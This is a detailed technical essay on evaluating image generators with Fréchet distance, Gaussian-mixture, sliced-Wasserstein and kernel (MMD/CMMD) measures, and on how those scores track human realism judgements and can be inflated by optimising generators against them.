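Text-to-image generators are often evaluated on COCO even though they did not train on it. An FD against COCO measures how closely the outputs resemble the content and composition of COCO's everyday scenes, which are often cluttered. Measuring how closely a generator matches its training set requires that set, or a held-out sample from the same source, as the reference. Even then, the prompts need to follow the same mix of subjects as the reference images. Otherwise, with a cluttered reference set, a generator asked for simple portraits may get a worse score than one that reproduces the clutter.

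## Measures that drop the Gaussian assumption

The Fréchet distance is zero for any two sets with the same mean and covariance, even if one is a smooth cloud and the other is four tight clusters. Three kinds of measure avoid this problem with less computation than an exact matching. The first fits several Gaussians to each set instead of one, the second solves the matching problem along one direction at a time, and the third compares average similarities between images.

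### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of Gaussians, called components. With enough components it can approximate any distribution. Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, use mixtures in a measure called WaM, which takes four steps:

1. Embed both sets of images and take the natural logarithm of every number, which makes the features easier to model.
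2. Fit a mixture of K components to each set. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each component and recomputing the components' weights, means and covariances.
3. Compute the Fréchet distance between every reference component and every generated component.
4. Find the cheapest transport plan between the two sets of components, with their weights as the masses.

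The result is

MW₂² = min over plans γ of Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ FD(reference component i, generated component j)

This has the same form as the formula for W2², with components in place of images. With K = 1 and no logarithm, it is the ordinary Fréchet distance. Luzi and colleagues chose K = 15 for Inception features, using a criterion that rewards a good fit to 50,000 ImageNet photographs and penalises extra parameters. Fitting 20 components took about 100 seconds and the remaining steps another 60, compared with about 20 seconds for FID.

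MW₂² is never smaller than the true W2² between the two mixtures, because the plan has to move each component as a block. The four-cluster example compared a round Gaussian with a variance of 1 in each direction to four equally likely points at (±1, ±1), and gave an FD of 0 and a W2² of 0.81. With one component for the Gaussian and four for the points, each point receives an even share of the whole Gaussian instead of the quadrant next to it. MW₂² is then 4, the sum of the squared distance from the centre to a point (2) and the Gaussian's total variance (2). Fitting many small components to the Gaussian would bring the value down towards 0.81, so the score depends on K as well as on the images.

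Mixtures also need more data, because 15 components mean 15 covariance matrices to estimate. Luzi and colleagues use 50,000 images because FID has little bias at that size. This leaves about 3,300 images per component on average, so WaM's sampling error should be larger than FID's.

In their tests, which used only networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, FID reacted more strongly than WaM to image changes that people could not see. Their method takes the logarithm of the features, which works for Inception because its features are never negative. CLIP embeddings contain negative numbers, so the method needs some adaptation for CLIP.

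### Sliced W2 and MIND

Finding the best matching is hard in many dimensions but easy in one, where it is enough to sort both lists and pair the numbers by rank. Berthet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use this in the Monge Inception Distance (MIND):

1. Draw M random directions, each a vector of length 1.
2. For each direction, take the dot product with every embedding, which gives one number per image.
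3. Sort the numbers for the generated images and those for the reference images separately.
4. Average the squared differences between numbers of the same rank.
5. Average the results over all directions and multiply by 3d, where d is the number of values in each embedding.

In the example with reference images at 0°, 60° and 120° and outputs at 0°, 60° and 60°, the projections on the horizontal axis are −0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the reference and 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the outputs, so the average squared difference is 1/3. On the vertical axis the two lists are identical, so the difference is 0. The average over all directions is 0.158. Projecting onto a random direction shrinks a squared distance by a factor of d, the number of dimensions, on average. Multiplying by d = 2 restores the scale and gives 0.316, slightly below the exact W2² of 0.333. MIND also multiplies by 3, but only to bring its values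 close to those of FID.

Unlike FD, sliced W2 is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Estimates of exact W2 improve very slowly as the sample grows, but sliced W2 avoids this problem because each projection has only one dimension. Berthet and colleagues found that 100 to 1,000 projection directions were enough.

In tests on a diffusion model trained on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images, MIND with 5,000 images correlated highly with FID with 50,000 during training, especially in the later stages. MIND needed only 5,000 images to reliably separate real-against-real distances from real-against-generated ones, while FID needed more than 10,000. FID was also worse than MIND at ranking sets of real images by how heavily they had been blurred, covered with faint squares or mixed with celebrity portraits.

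MMD matched MIND on these damage tests with 5,000 images and ordered five training stages about as well. The experiments therefore favour MIND over FID but show no clear advantage over kernel distances in sample size. MIND's close agreement with FID also means that it can replace FID using fewer resources, but this doesn't make it a better guide to image quality.

Computing MIND from 5,000 embeddings was more than 100 times faster than computing FID and took less than a tenth of the memory. The speedup saves only seconds, since Jayasumana and colleagues computed a Fréchet distance with 30,000 images in about 7 seconds on the same type of chip. Generating 5,000 images instead of 50,000 saves far more time.

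Berthet and colleagues also attacked the scores. They started with 4,096 copies of a single picture and gave each copy a target embedding, two for each of the 2,048 principal axes of the reference embeddings. The targets on axis u are

μ + αu and μ − αu, with α² equal to the total variance

If each target gets a weight proportional to the variance along its axis, the targets have exactly the reference mean and covariance, so their FD is zero. Berthet and colleagues then adjusted the pixels of each copy to bring its embedding closer to its target, without visibly changing the picture. This cut FID to 11.2% of its original value, MMD to 12.2% and MIND to 31.1%. MIND fell least, but it still dropped by more than two-thirds for a set that looked like one picture repeated 4,096 times.

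All these tests used Inception features, so the recommended 5,000 images and the factor of 3d would need checking again for CLIP. The method works with any embedding, and *APEX* applies sliced W2 to CLIP and DINOv2 features.

### MMD and CMMD

MMD starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two embeddings. It then compares three averages:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

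Here x and x′ are two different reference images, and y and y′ are two different generated images. If both sets come from the same distribution, an image is on average as similar to images in the other set as to other images in its own, so the terms cancel. Excluding pairs of an image with itself makes the estimate unbiased, so MMD needs no correction for sample size.

CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues at Google introduced in 2024, uses the Gaussian kernel

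k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The width σ sets the distance over which similarity fades. CMMD uses embeddings from the 336-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L/14, sets σ to 10 and multiplies the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (July 2026) calls CMMD "the modern standard" for perceptual quality and computes it on 2,000 samples.

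The main evidence for CMMD comes from a test on Muse, a Google text-to-image model that builds a picture over several iterations. Jayasumana and colleagues compared the full model, which runs 24 iterations for the base image and 8 to sharpen it, with a version stopped after 20 and 3. Both versions generated images for 1,633 prompts from the same random seeds, so the two images in each pair had nearly the same content. Three people judged each pair, and the image preferred by at least two of them won. The automatic scores used 30,000 COCO photographs as the reference.

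| | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won with human raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| FID∞ (lower is better) | 20.16 | 17.19 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |

CMMD agreed with the raters, while the three scores based on Inception rated the worse version as better. KID is also an MMD, with a different kernel, so dropping the Gaussian assumption was not enough to get the right answer. The switch to CLIP probably mattered more. The comparison did not include FD-CLIP, which would have helped separate the effect of the encoder from that of the distance. It also covered only one pair of models, one of which was made worse on purpose.

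CMMD also fell with each of Muse's eight sharpening iterations, while FID rose. Over the last five of Stable Diffusion's 100 steps, CMMD kept falling, but FID rose in the final two.

In another test, Jayasumana and colleagues distorted Muse images by a method other than blurring or adding noise. They converted each image into tokens, codes for small parts of the picture, replaced some of them at random and converted the result back. Replacing a fifth of the tokens made the images clearly worse. CMMD rose from 0.721 to 1.190, but FID fell from 21.40 to 18.02, which would normally indicate better images. They found the same pattern with images from Stable Diffusion and with distorted COCO photographs.

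In the Stable Diffusion test where FID needed more than 20,000 images to be reliable, CMMD stayed nearly constant from 5,000 to 30,000 images. Computing MMD from 30,000 embeddings took 0.07 seconds, about a hundredth of the time it took to compute FD.

Napolitano and Nguyen (2026), in *Gram-MMD*, describe a case where they consider CMMD wrong. The reference set was KITTI, a collection of real photographs taken from a moving car. CMMD rated a computer-rendered version of such street scenes as closer to KITTI than real photographs of individual cars. This ranking is wrong if the score is meant to measure realism, but reasonable if it is meant to measure how closely a set matches KITTI, because the photographs of individual cars have different content. Napolitano and Nguyen's own measure, which compares textures from the middle layers of a network, gave the opposite ranking.

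### The kernel width

Whether CMMD detects more than a difference in means depends on the scale of the embeddings. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) state in *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* that the CLIP embeddings are scaled to unit length. The code that computes the distance does not do this scaling, so it has to be done beforehand. For example, IQA-PyTorch, an open-source library of image-quality measures, has a version of Google's function in *Source code for pyiqa.archs.fid_arch* that uses the vectors exactly as it receives them.

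Squared distances between vectors of length 1 never exceed 4. With σ = 10, the kernel divides them by 200, so the exponent lies between 0 and −0.02 and the similarity between 0.98 and 1. In this range the exponential is almost a straight line:

k(x, y) ≈ 1 − ‖x − y‖² / 200

Let Vr and Vg be the total variances of the reference and generated sets, and D the distance between their means. The average squared distance is 2Vr between two reference images, 2Vg between two generated ones, and D² + Vr + Vg between a reference image and a generated one. Substituting these into the formula for MMD² gives

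MMD² ≈ [ 2(D² + Vr + Vg) − 2Vr − 2Vg ] / 200 = D² / 100

The variances cancel, so the CMMD score, which is multiplied by 1,000, is approximately 10 times the squared distance between the two means. By this approximation, the Muse scores of 0.721 and 0.951 correspond to distances of 0.27 and 0.31.

The table applies the kernel to the earlier example, with every pair included. The column for a width of 0.5 uses the same formula and factor of 1,000.

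| Outputs | 10 × squared distance between means | CMMD formula, σ = 10 | Same formula, σ = 0.5 | Exact W2² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60°, 120° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0°, 60°, 60° | 1.11 | 1.11 | 192 | 0.333 |
| 60°, 60°, 60° | 1.11 | 1.12 | 547 | 0.667 |
| 0°, 60°, 120°, 240° | 1.74 | 1.72 | 87 | 0.833 |

With σ = 10, the set with one missing type and the fully collapsed set get almost the same score. The narrow kernel separates them clearly, but it gives the set with the stray output at 240° the best score of the three faulty sets. Once two points are several kernel widths apart, their similarity is practically zero, so moving them further apart barely changes the score.

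If the two means coincide, CMMD can't exceed about 0.1, whatever else differs between the sets. In an extreme case, where the reference set is split between two opposite points and the generated set between two other opposite points at right angles to the first pair, CMMD is 0.099 even though the sets don't overlap. For comparison, the gap between the two versions of Muse was 0.23. MMD detected the four clusters that FD missed, but the points in that example were far apart relative to the kernel's width, which unit-length CLIP embeddings never are.

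If a generator only repeated one image, the best choice for the everyday photographs considered earlier would have a squared distance of 0.10 from the mean, so the generator's CMMD would be about 1. That is close to the shortened Muse's 0.951, even though the repeated image has no variety. The comparison is rough because the photographs and the Muse images may have gone through different CLIP models.

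The supplementary material defends the Gaussian kernel by writing it as an infinite series of polynomial kernels, which would let it detect differences of every order. For unit-length vectors the series is

exp(−‖x − y‖²) = e⁻² × (1 + 2(x·y) + 2(x·y)² + 1.33(x·y)³ + …)

But this series leaves out the width. With σ = 10, the coefficients 2, 2 and 1.33 become 0.01, 0.00005 and about 0.0000002, so the first term, which depends only on the means, has 200 times the weight of the second. Jayasumana and colleagues noticed that changing the width did not affect the overall trends much. One would expect this if all the widths they tried were large compared with the distances between embeddings, since each would give the same quantity multiplied by a constant.

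The difference between the variances is easy to recover from the first two averages in the formula. The average similarity among generated images minus the average among reference images is about (Vr − Vg)/100. For the repeated image, this is 5.3 when multiplied by 1,000, more than five times its CMMD. Reporting it next to CMMD would take no extra computation. Chen describes the same cancellation for kernel distances in general. When a generated set is too narrow, its similarities lie above the pooled average and those of the real images lie below it, so the two deviations offset each other in MMD. Chen's alternative, ZID, also uses the difference between the deviations, whose sign shows whether the generated set is too narrow or too spread out.

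If a program skips the scaling to unit length, distances can fall well outside the straight part of the kernel's curve. With vectors of length 10, two unrelated photographs would have a squared distance of about 106 and a similarity of 0.59. The score would then respond to spread, but would not be comparable with published CMMD values.

IQA-PyTorch's version also includes pairs that match an image with itself, which biases the estimate. With a kernel this wide, the bias is only about 0.002 for 5,000 images per set.

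### How much kernel distances miss

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, an October 2026 paper, prove the general result. As the width grows, MMD² with a Gaussian kernel approaches D²/σ², and differences in covariance contribute only terms of order 1/σ⁴. For two Gaussians with equal means, the leading term is

MMD² ≈ [ (Vr − Vg)² + 2‖Σr − Σg‖² ] / 4σ⁴

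where ‖Σr − Σg‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices.

They also tested which changes kernel distances detect in practice. They drew two separate samples from the same collection, changed one in a known way, and checked whether a statistical test detected the change. One change shifted every point by the same amount, and another pulled all points 10% of the way towards the mean. A third rotated the cloud slightly around its mean, which changes how the features vary together without changing the mean or total variance. The rotated cloud was at least as far from the original in W2 as the shifted one. The table gives the results for Inception features of CIFAR-10 with 780 images per set.

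| Change | Gaussian kernel, median width | Cubic kernel (KID) | Narrow Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 20 of 20 runs | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Contraction | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Rotation | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 26 of 50 |

The median-width kernel, a common default, sets σ to the median distance between images, while the narrow kernel sets σ² to 5% of the median squared distance. With 10,000 images per set, the median-width kernel detected the rotation in every run, but the cubic kernel detected it in only 2 of 5 runs even with 20,000. The Fréchet distance detected the rotation better than both default kernels, in 16 of 20 runs with 390 images per set, but it detected the shift in only 13 of 20.

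CMMD's kernel is much wider than any that Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tried, and they did not test CMMD on CLIP embeddings. In their simulations with 768-dimensional Gaussians, a quarter of the dimensions had a 5% larger spread in one set. With 2,000 points per set, the test found the difference in 96% of runs when σ² was half the median squared distance between points, 46% when it was equal to it and 24% when it was twice as large. CMMD uses a σ of 10, and the median distance between unrelated photographs in CLIP's space should be close to 1, so its σ² should be nearly 100 times the median squared distance. Its ability to detect such a change is probably lower still.

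Narrowing the kernel helps only up to a point. In their music and audio data, the test detected almost every rotation when σ² was 5% to 10% of the median squared distance, but at 1% it missed most of the simple shifts too. Napolitano and Nguyen found a similar limit with their texture features, where the best σ² was usually between 10% and 100% of the median squared distance.

Combining several kernel widths avoids having to choose one. *M3-Score* averages five Gaussian kernels, with widths based on the median squared distance in the two sets together. The generated images affect that median, so the widths differ between generators and the scores are not on exactly the same scale. Napolitano and Nguyen avoid this by taking the median from the reference set alone. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski recommend MMDAgg, a test that combines many kernels. It detected the rotation in at least 90% of runs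 on each of their five collections, but took about 16 times as much computation as a single kernel.

These weaknesses matter less when generated images are easy to tell from real ones. In ten comparisons, mostly between real generators and real data, the kernels detected every difference with 780 samples per set, except for one that the narrow Gaussian missed. The difference in means alone was usually large enough to detect. The choice of kernel matters more when comparing two good generators that are close together, or when trying to learn what kind of difference a score reflects.

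### Permutation tests

A distance by itself does not show whether a difference could be due to chance. Kernel distances have had a statistical test attached from the start. Gretton (2012) derived thresholds for MMD from theory, some from bounds on its sampling error and one from its behaviour in large samples. The permutation test that Hung recommends takes the threshold from the data instead, by comparing the original distance with the distances after random reshuffles of the pooled images. If B is the number of reshuffles, and "count" is how many of them give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is

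p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

If the two sets came from the same source, the labels "real" and "generated" would be arbitrary, and the original distance would be no more likely to be extreme than any of the shuffled ones. If 12 of 499 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, then p = (12 + 1)/(499 + 1) = 0.026, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The smallest possible p-value with 499 shuffles is 1/500 = 0.002.

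The method works for any distance, including FD and sliced W2. With a kernel distance, a program can compute all pairwise similarities once and only sum them again for each shuffle. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski ran 500 shuffles with 10,000 images per set in 90 seconds on one processor.

Chen applied a permutation test to the 512 noise images that had a better FID than real photographs. With ZID as the distance, none of 499 shuffles produced a score as large as the unshuffled one, so p = 0.002. For the real photographs, p was 0.328.

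The test can detect only differences that affect the distance it uses. If the kernel is so wide that MMD responds only to the means, a high p-value is not evidence that the two sets are equally varied. The images also have to be drawn at random. When the first half of a music collection stored by genre served as the reference, every test detected a difference between the two halves in all 20 runs.

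With enough images, nearly every generator gets a small p-value, which shows that it differs from the real data but not which of two generators is closer. To compare two music generators, MusicGen and Stable Audio, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski drew 20 random subsamples and counted how often each generator had the smaller distance to real recordings. With one audio encoder, Stable Audio was closer in 19 of the 20 subsamples under the median-width kernel, but MusicGen was closer in all 20 under the narrow kernel, and the data do not show which order is right.

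## Do the scores agree with human judgements of realism?

When two measures rank a pair of generators differently, people can settle which generator's output is more realistic by looking at the images. They can't easily judge from single images how varied the whole output is or whether it contains copies, so human ratings test only part of what a Fréchet distance measures. But if a score improves a lot and the images look no better, the score is hard to trust as a guide to quality.

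### Lowering FID by choosing images

An experiment from 2022 showed how far FID can fall without a clear visible improvement. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had already cut the FID of generated faces by 11% by matching their mix of ImageNet labels to that of the real photographs. They then chose the images so as to minimise FID directly:

1. Generate 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on the portrait collection FFHQ, and embed them with Inception-v3.
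2. Give each image a weight wᵢ and compute the weighted mean and covariance of the embeddings fᵢ. The mean, for example, is Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.
3. Adjust the weights step by step to make the Fréchet distance to the real photographs as small as possible.
4. Draw 50,000 of the images at random, with the weights as probabilities.

Suppose 10% of the real portraits show a seat belt, but only 5% of the generated ones do. Giving the generated images with seat belts slightly more than twice the weight of the others removes this mismatch without changing the generator or making any face more realistic.

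For the faces, FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78. The table shows how much the Fréchet distance fell for StyleGAN2 models trained on five collections, measured with Inception-v3 and with three other encoders that were not used to choose the images. ResNet-50, like Inception-v3, classifies ImageNet photographs, while SwAV learned from unlabelled images.

| Training images | Inception-v3 (FID) | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
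|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% |
| Cats | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| Cars | −63% | −33% | −10% | −5% |
| Places | −72% | −39% | −17% | −11% |
| Dogs | −42% | −17% | −6% | −5% |

The fall was largest for the two networks that classify ImageNet photographs. KID, the kernel distance on Inception embeddings, fell about as much as FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared the faces with the highest and lowest weights. Both groups contained realistic and visibly flawed faces in roughly equal proportions, so the method had not simply discarded the flawed images.

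The new selection matched the training set better in some respects, such as how often certain accessories appear. A 66% cut in FID would normally count as a breakthrough, but here the change in the images was barely visible.

The small changes in FD-CLIP show that little of the improvement carried over from Inception-v3, the network for which the images were chosen. FD-CLIP might still fall substantially if the weights were chosen to minimise it. The changes could also be small because FD-CLIP responds weakly to any change in the images, especially since the test used the small ViT-B/32 model.

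A second comparison makes weak sensitivity a less likely explanation. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose second network uses features from an ImageNet classifier to spot generated pictures. Its developers reported in 2021 that it greatly improved FID, although human raters found its faces worse and less varied than StyleGAN2's. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared versions of the two models with similar FIDs and similar variety. StyleGAN2's faces were less often distorted, and its FD-CLIP was about 40% lower.

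Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that Projected FastGAN learned to reproduce ImageNet-like details from the classifier that helped train it. These details lower FID because Inception-v3 learned the same categories. If this explanation is right, an encoder can give misleading scores to any generator that learned from a network similar to that encoder. They still consider FID dependable within a single training run or when only minor settings change.

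### The 41-generator study

Stein and colleagues tested the encoders on a much larger scale in 2023, using 41 generators that were each trained on one of four datasets: 13 on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ faces and 8 on LSUN bedrooms. The generators included GANs, diffusion models and several older types.

At least 25 people judged each generator, and each person judged only one. Participants saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or generated. They knew that exactly half were real, and they saw the right answer after each decision. The first 40 images were practice, and the next 200 counted. In total, 1,036 paid participants gave about 207,000 responses.

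The human error rate is the share of the 200 images, real and generated, that a participant classified wrongly. It is 0% if every generated image is obviously fake, and about 50% if people can only guess. The best generators for each dataset reached 44% on CIFAR-10, 39% on bedrooms, 33% on ImageNet and 30% on faces.

Two checks support the error rate as a measure of realism. A pilot found no significant difference between the first and second halves of the test, which suggests that participants did not learn to spot fakes as they went. The second check tested whether people mistook unusual images for fakes, which would penalise a varied generator. On ImageNet and the faces, how often people called a real image fake was unrelated to how unusual it was. The bedrooms showed a small relation, but it disappeared after removing the 6% of real images most often called fake, which included some computer-rendered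 rooms.

Outside CIFAR-10, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between human error rates and any common score based on Inception-v3. The table shows rank correlations calculated from the scores and error rates they list. A value of 1 means a lower Fréchet distance always went with a higher human error rate, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a lower distance always went with a lower error rate.

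| Training images | Generators | FID | Fréchet distance on DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| Bedrooms | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| Faces | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Much of the failure on ImageNet and the bedrooms comes from FID ranking GANs above diffusion models. On ImageNet, StyleGAN-XL had a better FID than the diffusion model LDM (2.91 against 4.29), but people made errors on 31% of LDM's images and only 15% of StyleGAN-XL's. The DINOv2 distance ranked the two models in the same order as people did, at 112 for LDM and 215 for StyleGAN-XL.

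Part of the disagreement could be legitimate, because a Fréchet distance also penalises lost variety and the error rate does not. The strongly guided version of DiT had the highest error rate on ImageNet, but its images within each category were very similar, and its FID was the worst of the 11. Without this model, the rank correlation for FID is still only 0.14, compared with 0.81 for DINOv2. Lost variety can't explain the rest. GigaGAN, for instance, had less variety within each category than most diffusion models but a better FID than many of them.

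DINOv2's success did not extend to the faces, where its ranking of the generators agreed with human judgements no better than FID's ranking did. With only nine generators, neither correlation is statistically significant. DINOv2 gave LDM the best score, although people found images from three other generators more realistic.

Stein and colleagues found that distances computed with CLIP also agreed with people far better than those computed with Inception-v3, but only for larger versions of CLIP, such as ViT-L/14. DINOv2 and MAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, also agreed far better than Inception-v3, as did DreamSim, except on ImageNet. The small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, agreed poorly. Betzalel and colleagues had used it when they proposed replacing Inception with CLIP, and the 2022 experiments on faces also used it.

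Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2 over CLIP, though scores from both encoders correlate well with human error rates. They base this preference partly on heatmaps taken from different depths in the two networks, and partly on the finding that CLIP organises images mainly by object. The evidence for replacing Inception-v3 with either encoder is therefore much stronger than the evidence for choosing DINOv2 over CLIP.

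The distance formula matters less than the encoder, but a poor formula can still give poor scores with a good encoder. Stein and colleagues tried a quick approximation of sliced W2 that uses only the two means and the average squared length of the embeddings in each set. For several encoders, it agreed poorly with human judgements, and it barely changed when the images lost variety. If all embeddings have length 1, the average squared lengths are equal, so the approximation depends only on the means, as CMMD nearly does.

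### The FD ratio

These older studies compare generators with one another, but a ranking does not show how far the best one is from real photographs. In April 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, proposed a score that includes the real-against-real baseline. The FD ratio for an encoder is

FD ratio = FD(generated, training set) / FD(held-out real images, training set)

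For ImageNet, the held-out images are the 50,000 photographs in its official validation set. Their Fréchet distance from the training set is 1.68 on Inception-v3, 14.2 on DINOv2 and 5.6 on CLIP. Dividing by this distance makes scores from different encoders comparable and gives the validation set a score of exactly 1. The CLIP distance uses the 1,024 numbers that ViT-L/14 produces before its final projection, so it is on a different scale from distances between unit-length vectors.

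The small version of pMF, a generator that makes an image in a single step, has an FID of 3.31, about twice the 1.68 of the validation images. Its CLIP distance is 130.6, which is 23.3 times the validation images' 5.6. The generator therefore looks close to real photographs when measured with Inception-v3, but very far from them when measured with CLIP.

Yang and colleagues describe a ratio of 2 as meaning twice as far from the training set. But the Fréchet distance is a squared distance, so a ratio of 2 means only about 1.4 times as far, and a ratio of 23.3 means 4.8 times as far.

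The ratio also depends on the number of images, so ratios are comparable only when they use the same number. This is because most of the real-against-real distance is probably sampling error. Suppose the entire real-against-real distance of 5.6 on CLIP comes from having only 50,000 images, and pMF's distance of 130.6 includes the same error. With 10,000 images, the error would be five times as large, or 28, and pMF's distance would rise to 125 + 28 = 153. The ratio would then fall from 23.3 to 5.5 for the same generator.

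Many recent generators have an FID below 1.68, the FID of real photographs. BAR-L, for example, scores 1.01 and RAE-XL 1.16. These scores mean that 50,000 of their images match the training set's mean and covariance on Inception-v3 better than 50,000 new photographs do. They can't mean that the images are more realistic than photographs. On CLIP, the two generators' ratios are 5.98 and 7.87, and none of the earlier systems that Yang and colleagues tested did better than BAR-L.

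Yang and colleagues found that people chose real photographs more often than images from the strongest generator in their test, even though the generator had a lower, and therefore better, FID. They showed 17 participants pairs of grids, each with nine images of the same ImageNet category, and asked which grid had the higher visual fidelity. The participants gave 2,929 valid votes, with ties counted as half a vote for each side. The generator was the large version of pMF after further training on Fréchet distances, and its FID was 0.77, less than half that of the validation photographs.

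This test is much smaller than the 2023 study, and it asks people to compare sets of images. Stein and colleagues had criticised an earlier study for doing this, because one bad image can decide the vote for the whole set. For example, a generator that makes eight excellent images and one of a deformed dog may lose to nine ordinary photographs. The result is still good evidence that an FID below 1.68 does not mean the generated images are better than real ones.

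### Training a generator on its own score

FD can also serve as a training target, because a training program can trace its calculation backwards to work out how to change the generator to lower the distance. However, a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images, while a training step usually handles about a thousand. When Yang and colleagues computed the distance from each batch of 1,024 images alone, training worsened the small pMF's FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

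Their solution, FD-loss, carries the statistics over from earlier batches. After each batch, the program updates a running mean:

new mean = β × old mean + (1 − β) × batch mean

It updates the average products of the embedding's numbers in the same way, and computes the covariance from these two averages. With β = 0.999, each batch contributes 0.1% and the statistics cover roughly the last thousand batches. It corrects the generator using only the images in the current batch, which keeps the computation manageable.

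In each run, Yang and colleagues started from the small pMF and trained it on different encoders. ConvNeXt-v2 is a newer ImageNet classifier, and SigLIP 2, like CLIP, was trained on images with captions. None of the runs used CLIP for training, so the CLIP ratio is an independent check.

| Encoder used for training | FID | FD ratio on that encoder, before and after | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
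| None | 3.31 | | 23.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 1.98 → 0.48 | 21.1 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 1.93 → 0.34 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 10.1 → 2.1 | 15.8 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.8 → 1.1 | 13.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 31.0 → 3.6 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | | 9.8 |

Training on Inception-v3 cut FID by about three-quarters but the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP 2 raised FID above its starting value but lowered the CLIP ratio much more than Inception-v3 did. In Yang and colleagues' sample images, the models trained on these newer encoders produced objects with better structure than the model with the lowest FID. In the human test, people preferred the models trained on the combination in the last row to the original models, for all three generator families. That test did not compare the encoders with one another.

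With another generator, JiT-L, training on Inception-v3 alone improved FID but made some other scores worse. JiT-L normally takes 50 steps to generate an image and has an FID of 2.59. FD-loss turned it into a one-step generator with an FID of 0.77, but its MAE ratio rose from 8.1 to 15.3, and its CLIP ratio hardly changed, from 25.8 to 25.3.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately optimised for the Inception-based scores, using a learning rate 100 times their usual one. The resulting model had an FID of 2.09, better than the original's 3.31, and an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts.

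### What happens to CLIP's score as a target

SigLIP 2 also learned from captions, so results from training on it are the closest evidence of what would happen if developers trained on CLIP. Training on SigLIP 2 lowered the ratio by 88% on SigLIP 2 itself, compared with 58% on DINOv2, 53% on CLIP and 34% on MAE. The generator improved on all four encoders, but most on the one it was trained on. A low FD-CLIP would probably exaggerate the progress of a generator trained on CLIP in the same way.

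Scores can differ widely even between two encoders that learned from captions. The largest JiT model started with ratios of 11.9 on SigLIP 2 and 20.4 on CLIP. After training on SigLIP 2, Inception-v3 and MAE, the ratios fell to 1.7 and 10.4. Someone who looked only at SigLIP 2 would conclude that the model's images nearly matched real photographs.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later named this effect Fréchet hacking in *AdvFD* and demonstrated it in two ways. First, they froze the small pMF and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, optimised only to lower FID. The pattern left visible fine-grained artefacts, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. Second, they trained the small JiT model on Inception-v3. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its ratio on Inception-v3 fell by 29.4%, while its ratio on CLIP rose by 8.5%.

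If an encoder discards some information, the generator can change images in ways that do not affect the score, and it can keep doing so as long as the encoder is fixed. AdvFD therefore adds an encoder that changes during training. Training alternates between updating the generator to lower the Fréchet distance and updating the added encoder to raise it, so the added encoder keeps learning to detect the remaining differences between real and generated images.

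If the encoder multiplied all its outputs by 2, the distance would grow fourfold even though the images were no more different. Gao and colleagues prevent this by shifting and rescaling the embeddings so that those of the real images always have a mean of zero and, as nearly as possible, a variance of 1 in every direction. When they left this step out, the small JiT's FID rose to 10.69.

With the step, the method improved the small JiT's FID from 1.00 to 0.79. Its average ratio on ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, none of which was used in training, fell from 8.45 to 6.03, which is still far from the 1 that real photographs score. Extra computation alone does not explain the gain, because FD-loss with the same computing time reached only 8.63. Adding the same extra encoder but keeping it fixed gave 8.71.

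Training on a score is the most direct way to make it a less reliable measure of realism. Using FD-CLIP to pick the best of many training runs can have the same effect more slowly, since some runs will score well because CLIP misses their flaws. The risk is smaller because developers aren't adjusting the images to suit CLIP, but it grows with the number of runs.

### CLIP, DINOv2 or an average

CLIP's main advantage over Inception-v3 is that it was not trained on ImageNet's category labels, so its scores depend much less on whether a generator reproduces those categories. Scores from the larger CLIP models also agreed well with human judgements in the 2023 study, and they show large differences between real photographs and generators that FID rates above the photographs. The larger models do well at ranking 11 generators that differ mainly in overall quality, but they miss details such as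 lettering, counts and orientation.

In published tests, distances computed with DINOv2 agree best with human error rates on ImageNet and bedrooms. Stein and colleagues found that DINOv2's Fréchet distance needed 20,000 images to reach the relative error that Inception's reached with 50,000. On ImageNet, distances from the smaller DINOv2 ViT-B/14 matched human judgements about as well as those from the L/14 version, and the smaller model ran about four times as fast, which makes it practical for checking a generator during training.

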